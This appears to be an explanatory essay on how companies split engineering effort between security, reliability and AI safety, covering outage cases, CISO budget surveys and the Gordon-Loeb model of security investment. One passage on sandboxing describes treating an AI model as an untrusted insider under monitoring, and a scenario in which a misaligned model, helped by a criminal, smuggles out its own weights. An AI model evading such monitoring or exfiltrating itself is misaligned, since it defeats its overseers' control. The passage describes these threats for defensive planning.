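# How technology companies divide engineering effort between security, reliability and safety

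## Security, reliability and safety as kinds of engineering work

Technology companies employ engineers mainly to build products, but those engineers also spend part of their time preventing harm. They repair flaws that a hacker could use and keep services running when a server breaks. At companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), they also check whether a new model would help someone attack a power grid. This preventive work takes time away from new features, so every company has to decide how to divide its engineers' time. The division has drawn attention lately because of AI. Software companies have been deciding how much effort to put into security for decades, and some people argue that their record indicates how much AI developers will put into safety. Comparing the two takes care because engineers use "security", "reliability" and "safety" in overlapping ways.

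### Definitions

Security engineering stops an adversary from misusing or damaging a system. Reliability engineering keeps a system working despite faults, heavy load and mistakes. AI safety engineering keeps an AI system from causing serious harm, whether through its own behaviour or misuse. It includes training a model to behave as its developer intends (alignment), testing it for dangerous abilities, monitoring its use and limiting what it can access.

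A defence against chance may fail against a person who has studied it, so an adversary changes the engineering a good deal. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) illustrates this with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may garble the message, so Alice attaches a checksum, a short number that she computes from the text. Bob repeats the calculation, and if his number differs from hers, he knows that something went wrong. The checksum does not protect against Eve, who rewrites the message on purpose, because she can compute a new checksum to match. To detect Eve's changes, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key. The paper uses the example to separate safety from security. Noise on a line is really a reliability problem, but the contrast with a deliberate attack holds under either label.

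Safety and security also differ in what they protect. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) describes safety work as protecting the surroundings from the system, and security work as protecting the system from its surroundings. A security or reliability failure usually hurts the company and its customers first, while a safety failure can injure people who never used the product, such as a pedestrian in the path of a self-driving car. The distinction is not sharp, since a theft of customer records often harms the customers more than the company.

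A system can become more reliable without becoming safer. The textbook chapter *Safety* gives an example from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson. Thicker walls make a tank of flammable gas more reliable because the tank bursts less often, but when it does burst, the pressure may be higher and the explosion worse. A valve that releases gas when the pressure rises makes the tank safer even if the walls stay thin. The chapter applies the same reasoning to machine learning, where a more accurate model makes fewer mistakes but each remaining mistake can do as much damage as before.

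Misuse is the hardest problem to classify. Lin and colleagues put deliberate misuse under security, and so does *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025), which sets out terms for work at the chip maker NVIDIA. The International AI Safety Report, a review that many governments support, puts it under safety. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) proposes separate terms for safety and security in Chinese, which uses the single word *anquan* for both. It takes a middle position on misuse, counting "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as a safety problem but not misuse by an adversary who adapts. A filter that stops a chatbot from helping with a cyberattack may therefore count as safety work at one company and security work at another.

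Khlaaf has a different complaint, that AI developers confuse safety with alignment. In older branches of engineering, making a product do what its makers intend is an ordinary requirement. Safety concerns the harm that the product may do to others even when it works as intended. For instance, a self-driving car is required to get into the correct lane before a turn, but a separate safety requirement forbids it to cross a lane boundary if that would force another driver to brake or swerve hard. The distinction affects how effort is counted, because training a model to follow instructions makes it a better product and perhaps a safer one. A company that counts all of this training as safety will seem to do more safety work than one that counts it as product development.

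### Three cases

An expired certificate is mostly a reliability failure, although certificates exist for the sake of security. A certificate is a small file that proves a server's identity to the browsers and mail programs that connect to it. After its expiry date, those programs refuse the connection or warn the user. *Post Mortem* (2026), by the email-forwarding company ImprovMX, describes one case. In April 2026 the company's staff made a mistake while replacing the credential that handled renewals, and renewals began to fail without any alarm. The certificate expired late on 14 May. For about six hours, customers whose mail programs check certificates could not send email, and more than five of those hours passed before a report on customer departures mentioned the problem. Less than three weeks later, a failed renewal took down MIT's site for professional courses for an hour, according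 to Patti's *MIX XPro Outage #7* (2026). MLex's *BOE reports five disruptions to its high-value payments system RTGS* (2025) lists an expired certificate among the causes of a year's disruptions at the Bank of England. Nobody attacked ImprovMX or MIT, and what would have helped is a piece of reliability work, an alarm on failed renewals.

When a thief logs in with a stolen password, every component works as designed and the service stays up. Preventing this is security work because the harm comes from an adversary. Such work includes asking for a second proof of identity at login and limiting what each account can reach. In a chapter on resilience, engineers at Google point out that an attacker with one user's credentials can potentially get into every device on an undivided network. Dividing the network into compartments limits that damage. It also limits the damage from accidents, because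 an overload in one compartment need not spread to the rest, so a company could reasonably count the same project as security or reliability work.

AI developers often test new models in a sandbox, an environment with little or no connection to anything outside it. The technique comes from security. When Google began to run outside customers' code on its own machines, in a service called App Engine, its engineers replaced the built-in functions for reaching the network and the file system with restricted versions. They expected some of these defences to fail, so they added more layers, including one that shut down any program that made an unexpected request to the operating system. Over the next five years, the team caught a few people exploiting flaws in the software. All of them were security researchers, and the layers contained their exploits.

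With an AI model, the untrusted code is the company's own product. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from advanced AI. The developer first tries to train a model that does not pursue harmful goals. In case that fails, the developer also treats the model as an "untrusted insider", like an employee who might be a spy, and restricts and monitors what it can do. This is safety work because the danger lies in the system's own behaviour, but the methods come from security, and a security engineer may well do it. The paper also describes a mixed case, in which a criminal helps a misaligned model smuggle out its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A sandbox helps against both the model and the criminal. Counting only the safety team's hours could miss such work, while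 adding up the hours claimed by the safety and security teams could count it twice.

### Conflicts between the goals

Preventive work competes with new features, and its own goals can also conflict. When the power fails, an electronic lock must either open or stay locked. Opening keeps the door usable, which makes it more reliable, and lets people leave the building. Staying locked is more secure, because a burglar could otherwise get in by cutting the power. Software designers face the same choice. A server that cannot load its list of permitted users can admit everyone or no one. Google's engineers call the principles of reliability and security "clearly at odds" in such cases, and advise each organisation to decide first on the minimum level of security it will always keep.

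Cloudflare, whose network carries and filters traffic for many websites, ran into this conflict on 5 December 2025 while responding to a newly disclosed flaw in React, a set of tools for building websites (Cloudflare, 2025). To protect customers, its engineers increased the amount of each request that the company's filter examines, and they introduced this change gradually. An internal testing tool could not handle the new size, so they switched it off using a system that sends changes to every server within seconds. That triggered a bug that had been in the code for years. For about 25 minutes, websites that accounted for some 28% of the web traffic on Cloudflare's network returned errors. Among other remedies, the company announced that it would make more of its systems fail open. If a configuration file were corrupt, a server would return to a known good state or pass traffic along without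 scoring it for threats, instead of dropping it. This keeps websites up but sometimes lets unchecked traffic through.

The outage also affected people who had no dealings with Cloudflare. TechInformed reported that users could not access the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase or Anthropic's chatbot site, Claude.ai. This is external harm, the harm from a failure that falls on people other than the company that could have prevented it.

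Fixing a security problem can make a system less reliable, and fixing the reliability problem can bring the security problem back. *Design Tradeoffs*, another chapter by Google engineers, considers an online shop that avoids storing card numbers by using an outside payment provider. This makes the shop more secure, but the shop cannot sell anything while the provider is down. It could queue orders until the provider returns, but a queue that survives a crash may need to be stored on disk, which puts card data back into the shop's own systems. A dishonest employee might even cut the link to the provider to fill the queue and steal from it.

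### Who does the work

Large software companies usually have a central security team, often led by a chief information security officer (CISO), that sets standards, reviews designs and responds to attacks. Reliability engineers maintain running services. Google says its reliability engineers also build shared systems such as backups and load balancing, which spreads requests across many machines. Product engineers write the features and fix flaws in their own code.

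The division of security work between central and product teams varies. *Understanding Roles and Responsibilities*, by Adkins, Vesuna and colleagues, describes Google's central security team as a peer of product engineering, led by a vice president and independent enough to raise problems before a launch. Product groups also have a "security champion", typically a senior engineer who deals with the central team, and Android and Chrome have their own security teams.

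What an outsider sees depends heavily on how much a company relies on dedicated staff rather than spreading the work across all its engineers. Adkins and colleagues give the example of a company with six products, each behind 20 firewalls (filters that control which network connections get through). A central team could maintain all 120 firewalls, but it would have to know all six products well. Alternatively, the security team could run an automated system that checks and installs changes, and let the six product teams propose them. The company might then do as much security work with fewer security specialists, and people whose job titles do not mention security would do some of it. Adkins and colleagues favour spreading the work, and warn that the same failures will keep happening if a company leaves it to an isolated team that cannot require changes from anyone else.

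AI developers need all of these people and some others. Alignment teams train and supervise models so that they behave as intended. Evaluation teams measure dangerous abilities, for example by giving a model tasks that stand in for the steps of a real attack. Safeguards teams build the filters and monitors that catch misuse, and restrict access to the riskier abilities. A red team also has to attack the safeguards to find their weaknesses. Shah and colleagues recommend keeping this team separate from the people who built the safeguards and giving it advantages, such as full knowledge of how the safeguards work, because a real adversary may try much harder than a tester would. The boundaries are loose here too, since safety training is one stage in producing a model and engineers outside the safety teams probably do some of it.

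### Measuring effort

Headcount is often the easiest measure of effort for an outsider to obtain, since job titles are visible, but it omits product engineers who spend part of their time fixing security flaws. Spending includes tools and contractors as well as salaries, but the total depends on what a company chooses to count as security or safety. Engineer hours measure the work most directly, but a company can report them only if its engineers record how they spend their time.

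At AI developers, effort can also be measured in computing power, because safety experiments need the same scarce chips that train and run new models. Even a small team can use a lot of it. *Safety* notes that some methods for checking whether small changes to an input would alter a model's answer use as much computing power as several thousand ordinary runs of the model.

Authority is harder to measure. A small team that can stop a release may prevent more harm than a large one that can only give advice. Some companies set out the power to stop releases in a rule, such as an error budget, which halts new releases once a service has exceeded its allowed level of failure. Others use that power in an emergency. Cloudflare froze changes to its network after the December outage. Two weeks later, it published a repair plan with "Code Orange" status, which gives a project priority over all other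 work at the company (Cloudflare, 2025).

Counting security specialists can rank companies differently from counting the hours all engineers spend on security. For example, two companies could each have 1,000 engineers who work 40 hours a week. If Company A has 50 security specialists and its other 950 engineers each spend one hour a week on security, its weekly total is 2,950 hours. If Company B has only 10 specialists but its other 990 engineers each spend four hours a week on security, its total is 4,360 hours. Company A has five times as many specialists, but Company B spends about 48% more hours on security. A survey that covered only security staff would not show that Company B spends more time on security.

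## How much companies spend on security

Companies rarely publish their security budgets, so most available figures come from surveys of chief information security officers (CISOs). One of the most detailed sources is IANS and Artico Search's *2025 Security Budget Summary Report*. IANS sells research and advice to security executives, and Artico Search recruits them. Between April and August 2025, 587 CISOs reported their budgets and staff numbers. About 88% worked in the United States, 21% worked at technology companies, and slightly more than half worked at companies with over $1 billion in yearly revenue. The CISOs volunteered, so the sample was not random. They also had some interest in the results, because the two firms encourage CISOs to cite the averages when they ask for more money.

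Security averaged 8.6% of companies' information technology (IT) spending in 2020. The share rose to 11.9% in 2024 and fell to 10.9% in 2025. Security spending is small relative to revenue.

| Year | Security as a share of IT spending | Security as a share of revenue | Average growth in security budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 8.6% | 0.50% | – |
| 2021 | 9.9% | 0.49% | 16% |
| 2022 | 9.9% | 0.48% | 17% |
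| 2023 | 11.6% | 0.63% | 6% |
| 2024 | 11.9% | 0.69% | 8% |
| 2025 | 10.9% | 0.69% | 4% |

Security budgets grew by 4% on average in 2025, but their share of IT spending fell because IT spending grew faster. IANS and Artico Search attribute the faster growth to AI, cloud computing and software purchases that companies had put off.

Some of the year-to-year change probably comes from differences in who answered. In 2023, for example, security spending as a share of revenue rose by almost a third, while the average budget grew by only 6%. A single company would see both only if its revenue fell by about a fifth. The table is therefore a better guide to the rough size of security budgets than to how they changed over time.

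Hinton (2026) reports in *AI Security Spending Takes Priority. Most Budgets Stay Flat Or Shrink* that the average budget grew by 5% in the 2026 edition, but median growth was zero. About 45% of CISOs had flat budgets and 10% had cuts. Budgets grew by an average of 14% at venture-backed companies and 1% at government bodies and nonprofits. Among CISOs with growing budgets, 48% attributed this to increased business or operational risk and only 3% to a major breach in their industry. Among those with shrinking budgets, 78% cited company-wide cost-cutting.

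AI was the most common priority for new spending, chosen by 69% of CISOs, who could pick more than one. It accounted for only 3% of the average security budget, but that figure leaves out a good deal of spending because 38% of organisations pay for AI security from their IT, data or innovation budgets.

Other surveys suggest faster growth. In a survey for DNSFilter, which sells network filtering, 74.5% of respondents had a larger security budget than a year earlier, according to Help Net Security's *Companies are spending more on AI governance and getting less control* (2026). Cognizant's *Cybersecurity's new AI baseline* (2026) reports 97% in a poll of 201 security leaders at American companies. The consultancy BCG found that over 80% of about 300 leaders were continuing to increase budgets into 2027.

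These organisations all sell security products or advice, and they may reach customers who already spend more. BCG's figure also includes planned spending, which tends to be higher than actual spending. In the 2026 IANS survey, 64% of CISOs expected a budget increase the following year, but only 45% had received one that year.

### Why the averages do not multiply

RH-ISAC and IANS's *CISO Benchmark 2026* (2026) covers retailers, restaurants, hotels and other consumer businesses. RH-ISAC is an association through which these companies share information about attacks. The survey began in December 2025, and 201 CISOs answered it, nearly all of them from member companies. On average, their companies spent 3.9% of revenue on IT, 0.75% of revenue on security, and 5.8% of the IT budget on security.

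These three figures are inconsistent. A company that spends 3.9% of its revenue on IT, and 5.8% of that on security, spends 0.23% of its revenue on security, less than a third of the 0.75% average.

Multiplying average ratios can give the wrong result, even when every company's answers are exact. Suppose one company spends 2% of its revenue on IT and 4% of that on security, while another spends 10% on IT and 20% of that on security. Security costs the first company 0.08% of revenue and the second 2%, so the average is 1.04%. But the average IT share is 6% and the average security share is 12%, which multiply to only 0.72%. The true average is higher because the company that spends a larger share of revenue on IT also spends a larger share of its IT budget on security. In general, the average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures how much the two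 quantities rise and fall together.

In the retail survey, this effect is too small to explain the gap. Given how many CISOs gave each answer, the covariance could add at most about 0.07 percentage points among the answers included in the averages, which would raise 0.23% to about 0.3%.

Most of the remaining gap probably comes from how the survey collected its answers. RH-ISAC and IANS note that CISOs may have estimated their figures. The CISOs also chose from brackets, such as 0% to 0.5%, and the researchers treated each answer as the midpoint of its bracket. They excluded answers of "more than 10%" because that bracket has no midpoint. For security's share of the IT budget, this removed the 19% of respondents with the highest shares. If those companies spent 12% on average, including them would raise the mean from 5.8% to about 6.9%.

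The median company spent about 3% of its revenue on IT and 6% to 7% of its IT budget on security, which comes to roughly 0.2% of revenue. That is consistent with the median answer for security as a share of revenue, which was the lowest bracket, 0% to 0.5%. A typical retailer therefore probably spends well under the 0.75% average, because a minority of heavy spenders raises the average. The 0.69% in the broader IANS survey is also a mean, so it may overstate typical spending in the same way.

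Security budgets also vary with company size. In the 2026 edition, they ranged from about $1 million at companies with revenue of up to $100 million to more than $30 million at those with revenue above $10 billion (Jones, 2026, *AI is now leading driver of new cybersecurity spending*). A company with $100 million in revenue and a $1 million budget spends 1% of its revenue on security, while one with $10 billion in revenue and a $30 million budget spends 0.3%. The average of these two percentages is 0.65%, but the two companies together spend $31 million of their $10.1 billion in revenue, or 0.31%. An average that weights companies equally can therefore be far from the share of their combined revenue that goes to security.

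Security's share of spending also depends on which budget it is measured against. Avasant's *IT Security Making Up More of the IT Budget* compares security spending with the cost of operating IT, and finds shares between 6.3% and 7.1%, with little difference between small and large organisations. *Cybersecurity Budget 2027* (Treadwell, 2026) points out that if a company moves its industrial networks into the IT budget, security's share of that budget can fall even though the company's protection is the same.

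According to the surveys, security usually accounts for roughly 6% to 11% of IT spending and less than 1% of revenue. The surveys are too coarse to show that a company spending 8% of its IT budget on security does less security work than one spending 10%.

### From budgets to people

A company with $1 billion in yearly revenue that spends the average 0.69% on security has a security budget of $6.9 million. In the 2025 survey, 39% of the average budget went to staff, which would be about $2.7 million for this company. Assuming each person costs $200,000 a year including benefits, that would pay for about 13 people. It would pay for about 18 people at $150,000 each, or nine at $300,000.

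The rest of the money goes mostly to suppliers. Software accounted for 29% of the average budget in 2025 and outsourcing for 12%, with smaller amounts for projects, hardware and training. In 2026, software rose to 35% and staff fell to 37%, although part of the increase in software came from a new category for AI. Steve Martano, a partner at Artico Search, has said CISOs often have money for tools but not for more people, which leaves teams too small to use the tools fully. A company in this position may raise its security spending without adding much engineering time.

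Only some of those 13 people would work on the company's products, because much of a security budget protects the company's own laptops, accounts and networks. Software spending gives some idea of the split. Application security and product security tools, the two categories closest to the company's own code, accounted for 12% to 17% of security software spending, depending on the company's size. Security operations alone, which includes detecting and responding to attacks, accounted for about as much.

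IT budgets are also a poor guide to engineering effort because software companies usually pay the engineers who build the product from a research and development budget. The hours those engineers spend fixing flaws may not appear under IT or security.

The Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM), a study begun in 2008 of how companies secure the software they develop, provides a measure closer to engineering work. The 130 firms in Black Duck's *BSIMM14 Report* (2023) had about 270,000 developers and about 3,600 people in dedicated software security groups, or one specialist for every 75 developers.

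The ratio seems to have changed little. Security Boulevard's *[Infographic] BSIMM10 by the numbers* (2019) lists an average of one to 75 in the ninth edition and one to 73 in the tenth. The comparison with 2023 is loose, both because the older figures average the firms' ratios while the 2023 figure divides one total by another, and because the membership changes with each edition. Over the same period, the average software security group grew from about 13 people to about 28. This suggests that the firms in the study had more developers by 2023 and that the number of specialists grew roughly in proportion.

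Synopsys gave a larger figure for the fifteenth edition of BSIMM, describing 11,100 security professionals helping 270,000 developers, which would be one for every 24. But BSIMM14 gets the same 11,100 by adding 7,500 security champions to its 3,600 specialists. Champions also have other work, so counting each as a full-time security professional greatly overstates the effort.

Black Duck's *BSIMM16 Report* (2026) covers 111 organisations, which employ 223,700 developers, according to Digital IT News' *Black Duck Releases BSIMM16 on AI and Compliance Shifts in AppSec*. If the 2023 ratio still holds, about 3,000 specialists support those developers.

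Even the specialist ratio leaves out the time other developers spend on security, which may be the largest part of the work. If each of the 270,000 developers in the 2023 edition spent one hour of a 40-hour week on security, that would equal 6,750 full-time jobs, nearly twice the number of specialists. At 15 minutes each, it would equal about 1,700. None of these surveys measured those hours, so the total security effort could be anywhere from slightly more than 1% of engineering time to several times that.

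BSIMM firms are also unlikely to be typical, because they have organised software security programmes and chose to have outsiders assess them. At one software security specialist per 75 developers, a firm with 1,000 developers would have about 13 specialists, as many people as the whole security team in the $1 billion example.

### Work left undone

Most CISOs think their teams are too small. In the 2025 IANS survey, only 11% called their organisations adequately staffed. More than a third said they were stretched thin, and 53% said they were somewhat or significantly understaffed. Even among CISOs with at least 100 staff, only 22% called that number adequate. CISOs also reported that staff shortages had delayed or cancelled security projects.

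The cancelled projects are a real loss, but the 11% figure is weak evidence that companies employ too few security staff. The question was whether a CISO had enough staff to carry out the organisation's security agenda, so the answer depends on how ambitious that agenda is. Heads of other departments might well answer the same way.

Better evidence would come from whether companies use basic, well-understood controls such as patching, strong authentication, limited access rights and network separation. Black Duck reports that 86.9% of the firms in BSIMM14 had the basics of host and network security in place. About 17 of the 130 firms showed no evidence of this. Since these firms had formal security programmes, gaps are probably more common among companies in general.

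Many companies do not know whether their security tools work. In the DNSFilter survey, 61.5% of respondents could not say that all their security tools were properly configured, and 61.8% could not say that all of them were actively monitored. Such a company might gain more from having an engineer spend a few weeks on its existing tools than from buying another product.

In the RH-ISAC survey of retailers and hotels, 41% of CISOs listed finding and fixing vulnerabilities among their three main difficulties, up from 28% a year earlier. But the share who planned to make it a key project for the coming year fell from 49% to 37%. AI seems to have displaced it on some lists, since CISOs could name only three projects and many wrote in AI. 70% said conflicts between security and other IT priorities stood in the way of their plans, and 68% cited budget constraints.

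These answers do not show how long companies take to install a patch. A better measure would be the number of days between a supplier releasing a patch and a company installing it, especially for flaws that attackers already exploit. Software can record both dates, so the result would not depend on anyone's memory or opinion.

Self-reports can be far off, which is why measurement is important. When DNSFilter asked how many AI tools employees used for work, 0.5% of respondents said more than ten. Its network records from two business days in August 2026 showed 15.2% of organisations connecting to more than ten AI suppliers, about 30 times the share. The two groups were not identical, and a connection does not always mean use for work, but these differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap. CISOs may know their own budgets better than they know their colleagues' habits, so their answers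 about whether controls are in place deserve more doubt than their budget figures.

A larger security budget is poor evidence of better protection. Between 2024 and 2025, average security spending in the RH-ISAC survey rose from 0.57% to 0.75% of revenue, but the average score that CISOs gave their own programmes did not rise. They used a common scale from 1 to 5, based on a framework from the US standards agency NIST, and expected an 11% improvement in 2026. The respondents changed between the two years, and new defences can take time to work, so these figures do not prove that the money was wasted.

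### Interpreting low spending and frequent breaches

A company can spend little on security without neglecting it. It may hold little that a thief would want, or run simple systems that need less protection. It may also record security work under other budgets. One retail CISO told RH-ISAC and IANS that they saved money by transferring work to the company's business units, which did the work and paid for it themselves.

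Frequent breaches do not prove that companies spend too little on security, because incidents are also common among organisations that are strong in one area of it. In Cognizant's poll, 83% of organisations had experienced an AI-related security incident in the previous two years. Among those that performed best on any single fundamental, such as detection or remediation, the figure was lower, but still between 67% and 78%.

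Counts of incidents also depend on how well companies detect them. Cognizant found that organisations whose CISO led security reported the most incidents, and suggests that these organisations were better at detecting and reporting them. Suppose one company suffers ten intrusions and detects nine, while another suffers twenty and detects five. A survey would record nine intrusions at the first company and five at the second, although the first suffered half as many.

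Attackers choose their targets, which further complicates the comparison. A bank has more to steal than a furniture shop, so it may both spend more on security and suffer more attacks. Spending and breaches could therefore rise together across an economy even if every dollar of spending prevented some harm.

Showing that a company spends too little on security requires knowing what an extra dollar would prevent, and whether to count customers' losses as well as the company's own. Budget surveys provide neither. Unfinished basic work is stronger evidence of underspending, because the danger is familiar and the remedy is known. But a patch can break the system it is meant to protect, so engineers need time to test it. Cloudflare's outage in December 2025, for example, began with an urgent attempt to shield customers from a newly disclosed flaw. A delay of a few days may be sensible, but a delay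 of many months is much harder to defend when attackers are already using the flaw and the company has a tested patch.

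## How much a company should spend on security, for itself and for others

Another dollar of security spending is worthwhile for a company if it prevents more than a dollar of loss. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, turned this rule into a model that later researchers have extended and criticised. It describes a company deciding how much more to spend on protecting some information, such as a list of customers. The model uses four quantities:

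- L is the potential loss, meaning the damage from a breach multiplied by the probability that someone attacks.
- v is the probability that an attack succeeds if the company spends nothing new.
- z is the new spending.
- S(z,v) is the probability that an attack succeeds after the company spends z.

Without new spending, the company expects to lose vL. Spending z lowers the expected loss to S(z,v)L, so the net benefit is

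[v − S(z,v)]L − z.

The company chooses the z that maximizes this. Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar lowers the breach probability, but by less than the dollar before it. The company should therefore spend until the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss. If even the first dollar prevents less than a dollar of expected loss, the company should spend nothing new.

The model leaves out catastrophes. It treats a company as indifferent between a certain loss of $1 million and a 1% chance of losing $100 million. Gordon and Loeb consider this reasonable for ordinary losses but not for immense ones, since people will pay more than the expected loss to avoid those.

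### A worked example

Suppose that an attack is certain and a successful one would cost the company $10 million (L). Without new spending, the attack has an even chance of success (v = 0.5), so the expected loss is $5 million. One of the formulas that Gordon and Loeb study gives the breach probability after spending z dollars as S = v/(αz + 1), where α measures how productive the spending is. If α is 0.00001 per dollar, the first $100,000 halves the breach probability to 25%. Halving it again takes another $200,000, and the next halving takes a further $400,000.

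The company wants to minimise its total expected cost, which is its spending plus the loss that it still expects:

z + vL/(αz + 1).

The derivative of this cost is zero when αvL/(αz + 1)² = 1, so (αz + 1)² must equal αvL. Here αvL is 0.00001 × 0.5 × 10,000,000 = 50, and αz + 1 is therefore √50, or about 7.071. Solving for z gives

z = (7.071 − 1)/0.00001 ≈ $607,000.

The breach probability that remains is 0.5/7.071, or about 7.1%.

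The company still expects to lose $707,000, so its total expected cost is about $1.31 million, compared with $5 million if it had spent nothing. Spending another $100,000 would prevent only about $88,000 of expected loss. Counting only its own costs, a company can therefore be right to knowingly accept a roughly one-in-fourteen chance of a $10 million breach rather than spend more to reduce it.

The best amount to spend depends heavily on α, the productivity of security spending, which is difficult to estimate. If security spending were a tenth as productive, the best amount would be about $1.24 million, and a 22% chance of a breach would remain.

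### The 37% limit

The company in the example spends about 12% of the $5 million it would otherwise expect to lose. Gordon and Loeb proved that for two broad classes of S, the best amount never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss vL. The first class is S = v/(αz + 1)^β, with β at least 1, and the second is S = v^(αz+1). The example uses the first class with β = 1, for which the limit is 25%.

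The number e appears because under S = v^(αz+1), which equals v·e^(−cz) with c = −α ln v, each dollar removes the same fraction of the remaining risk. The company should stop spending when the last dollar prevents just one dollar of expected loss. This happens when cvL·e^(−cz) = 1, so z = ln(cvL)/c. Dividing z by the expected loss, vL, gives the share of that loss the company should spend, ln(y)/y, where y = cvL. This share reaches its maximum of 1/e when y = e.

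Under the same formula, a company should not always spend the most on its most vulnerable information. As v approaches 1, c approaches zero, so spending achieves almost nothing. Gordon and Loeb give an example with a potential loss of $400,000, in which new spending pays only if v is between about 0.1 and 0.7.

Highly vulnerable information can also need less money because it is easy to protect. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a practical guide to the model, describes a manufacturer that buys security in units of $1 million for two databases worth $100 million each. One has a 20% chance of a breach and the other 80%. The guide assumes that spending works better on the more vulnerable database, where the first million cuts the risk from 80% to 10%. After three million the risk is 1.25%, and a fourth million would reduce expected losses by only about $610,000. Risk falls more slowly for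 the safer database, so a fourth million there still reduces expected losses by $1 million, which covers its cost. The manufacturer therefore spends $4 million on the safer database and $3 million on the more vulnerable one.

The 37% limit does not hold for every S that meets Gordon and Loeb's assumptions, a question they had left open. Kjell Hausken published the first counterexamples, but these did not meet some of the assumptions. For instance, some let the first dollars achieve less than later ones. Willemson then showed in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (2006) that the limit can fail even when all the assumptions hold.

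Willemson started from the formula S = v(1 − z/b)^k, where b is the price of complete security and k is greater than 2. If k is only just above 2 and complete security costs as much as the expected loss, a company should spend nearly half of that loss. With an expected loss of $5 million, it would spend about $2.5 million and reduce the breach probability from 50% to about 12.5%. The formula lets the risk reach zero, which the original assumptions forbid, but Willemson showed how to change the end of the curve to avoid this without changing the optimal spending. If the curve doesn't have to meet a technical smoothness condition, k can be close to 1 and optimal spending can approach 100% of the expected loss. Each dollar then reduces the risk almost as much as the one before, so if spending is worthwhile at all, it remains worthwhile until the risk is nearly gone.

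*Investing in Cybersecurity* notes that the mathematicians Lelarge and Baryshnikov extended the 37% rule to many other functions, so it doesn't depend on two particular formulas. But it does require returns to diminish in certain ways, and a company can't assume that the returns on a real project will. They may not if the project prevents nothing until it is complete, as when replacing an old login system. Even where the rule holds, it gives only a maximum, and the best amount to spend may be far lower.

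### Harm to other people

Gordon and Loeb's L counts only the company's own loss. Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that poor incentives cause at least as much insecurity as poor technology. Problems are likely when the people who could protect a system are not the people who suffer when it fails. In one common kind of attack, criminals take over thousands of computers and use them to flood a website with traffic. Anderson reasoned that a computer's owner might spend $100 on software to protect it, but would hardly spend $1 to stop criminals from using it against Amazon.

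In 2015, Gordon, Loeb, Lucyshyn and Zhou added this external harm to the model. As *Investing in Cybersecurity* explains, they divide the loss from a breach into the company's private loss and the loss to other organisations and individuals. The private optimum is the spending that minimises the company's own expected costs. The social optimum minimises everyone's expected costs, and is calculated in the same way but using the sum of the two losses.

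Suppose that the breach in the worked example would cost outsiders a further $40 million. The total loss is then $50 million, and αvL is 0.00001 × 0.5 × 50,000,000 = 250. The square root of 250 is about 15.81, so

z = (15.81 − 1)/0.00001 ≈ $1.48 million.

The breach probability falls to 0.5/15.81, or about 3.2%. The following table compares this result with lower levels of spending.

| New spending | Breach probability | Company's expected cost, including spending | Outsiders' expected loss | Total |
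|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50% | $5.00 million | $20.00 million | $25.00 million |
| $300,000 | 12.5% | $1.55 million | $5.00 million | $6.55 million |
| $607,000 (private optimum) | 7.1% | $1.31 million | $2.83 million | $4.14 million |
| $1.48 million (social optimum) | 3.2% | $1.80 million | $1.26 million | $3.06 million |

Moving from the private to the social optimum costs the company $874,000 and reduces its own expected loss by only $391,000, so the company would lose about $483,000 by making the change alone. Outsiders would gain about $1.56 million, so the change would still benefit the company and outsiders as a group.

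Although the total loss is five times the company's own, the social optimum is only about 2.4 times the private one, because each further reduction in risk costs more than the last. Applied to the company's own expected loss, the 37% rule allows spending of up to $1.84 million, which is more than the social optimum. A company could therefore follow the rule and still spend too little or too much for society.

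### What buyers cannot see

Some of the people a breach harms are the company's customers. If they could judge a product's security, they would pay more for a more secure one, and the company would have a reason to protect them. Anderson argued that they usually cannot, and compared the market for security products to the used-car market described by the economist George Akerlof.

Suppose that 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad cars worth $1,000 each are for sale, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers have an even chance of getting either, so they will pay $2,000. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, and once buyers notice that only bad cars remain, the price falls to $1,000. Similarly, a software company that spends more on security may be unable to charge more for it if buyers can't tell how secure its software is, while a competitor that spends less can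 offer a lower price or release its product sooner.

Independent testing could help buyers, but only if the testers have the right incentives. Under the Orange Book, an American scheme, the government evaluated products that it would rely on. Under a later international scheme, the Common Criteria, the seller chooses and pays the laboratory, and can look for one that asks fewer questions. Anderson found the Common Criteria unsatisfactory in all of the about half a dozen disputed cases he had worked on. Disputed cases are not a fair sample of evaluations, but sellers have an incentive to choose a lenient laboratory in the other cases too.

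Better information about security would do little for people who are not customers. When criminals use other people's computers to flood a website with traffic, the website's owner did not choose the software on those computers. Even if buyers knew exactly how secure each product was, few would pay extra to protect a stranger.

### What incidents cost companies

Whether companies spend too little on security for their own good depends partly on what incidents cost them. Sasha Romanosky, a researcher at the American think tank RAND, studied a private dataset of 12,000 incidents that the data company Advisen compiled for insurers. According to RAND's *Cost of Cyber Incidents Not Large Compared with Other Business Losses* (2016), a typical breach cost about $200,000, and most incidents cost less than 0.4% of the company's yearly revenue. The estimates covered investigation, notices to customers,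 extra customer support, credit monitoring and legal action. For comparison, Romanosky cited an estimate that businesses lose 5% of their revenue to fraud.

Surveys had also found that customers were mostly satisfied with how companies responded to breaches. Romanosky concluded that companies had little incentive to invest more in security, and suggested that "maybe the firms are already doing the right thing". The security writer Bruce Schneier concluded more bluntly in *The Cost of Cyberattacks Is Less than You Might Think* that it often makes business sense to spend little on security and pay for the breaches.

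This evidence is weaker than it looks. The $200,000 is a median, as eWeek's *RAND Insurance Payout Study Hints at Smaller Average Data Breaches* points out, but the best level of spending depends on the mean. If 99 incidents cost $200,000 each and one costs $100 million, the median is $200,000 but the mean is about $1.2 million. eWeek also cites much higher estimates of $5.5 million a year from the Ponemon Institute and $150 million from the consultancy Deloitte, which tried to include lost customers and damage to a company's brand. These figures measure different things, and they vary widely partly because some costs are hard to observe.

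A company's losses also do not measure how much its security prevented. In the worked example, a company at its private optimum expects to lose $707,000, but with no new spending it would expect to lose $5 million. Someone who saw only the $707,000 might think the company had little to protect.

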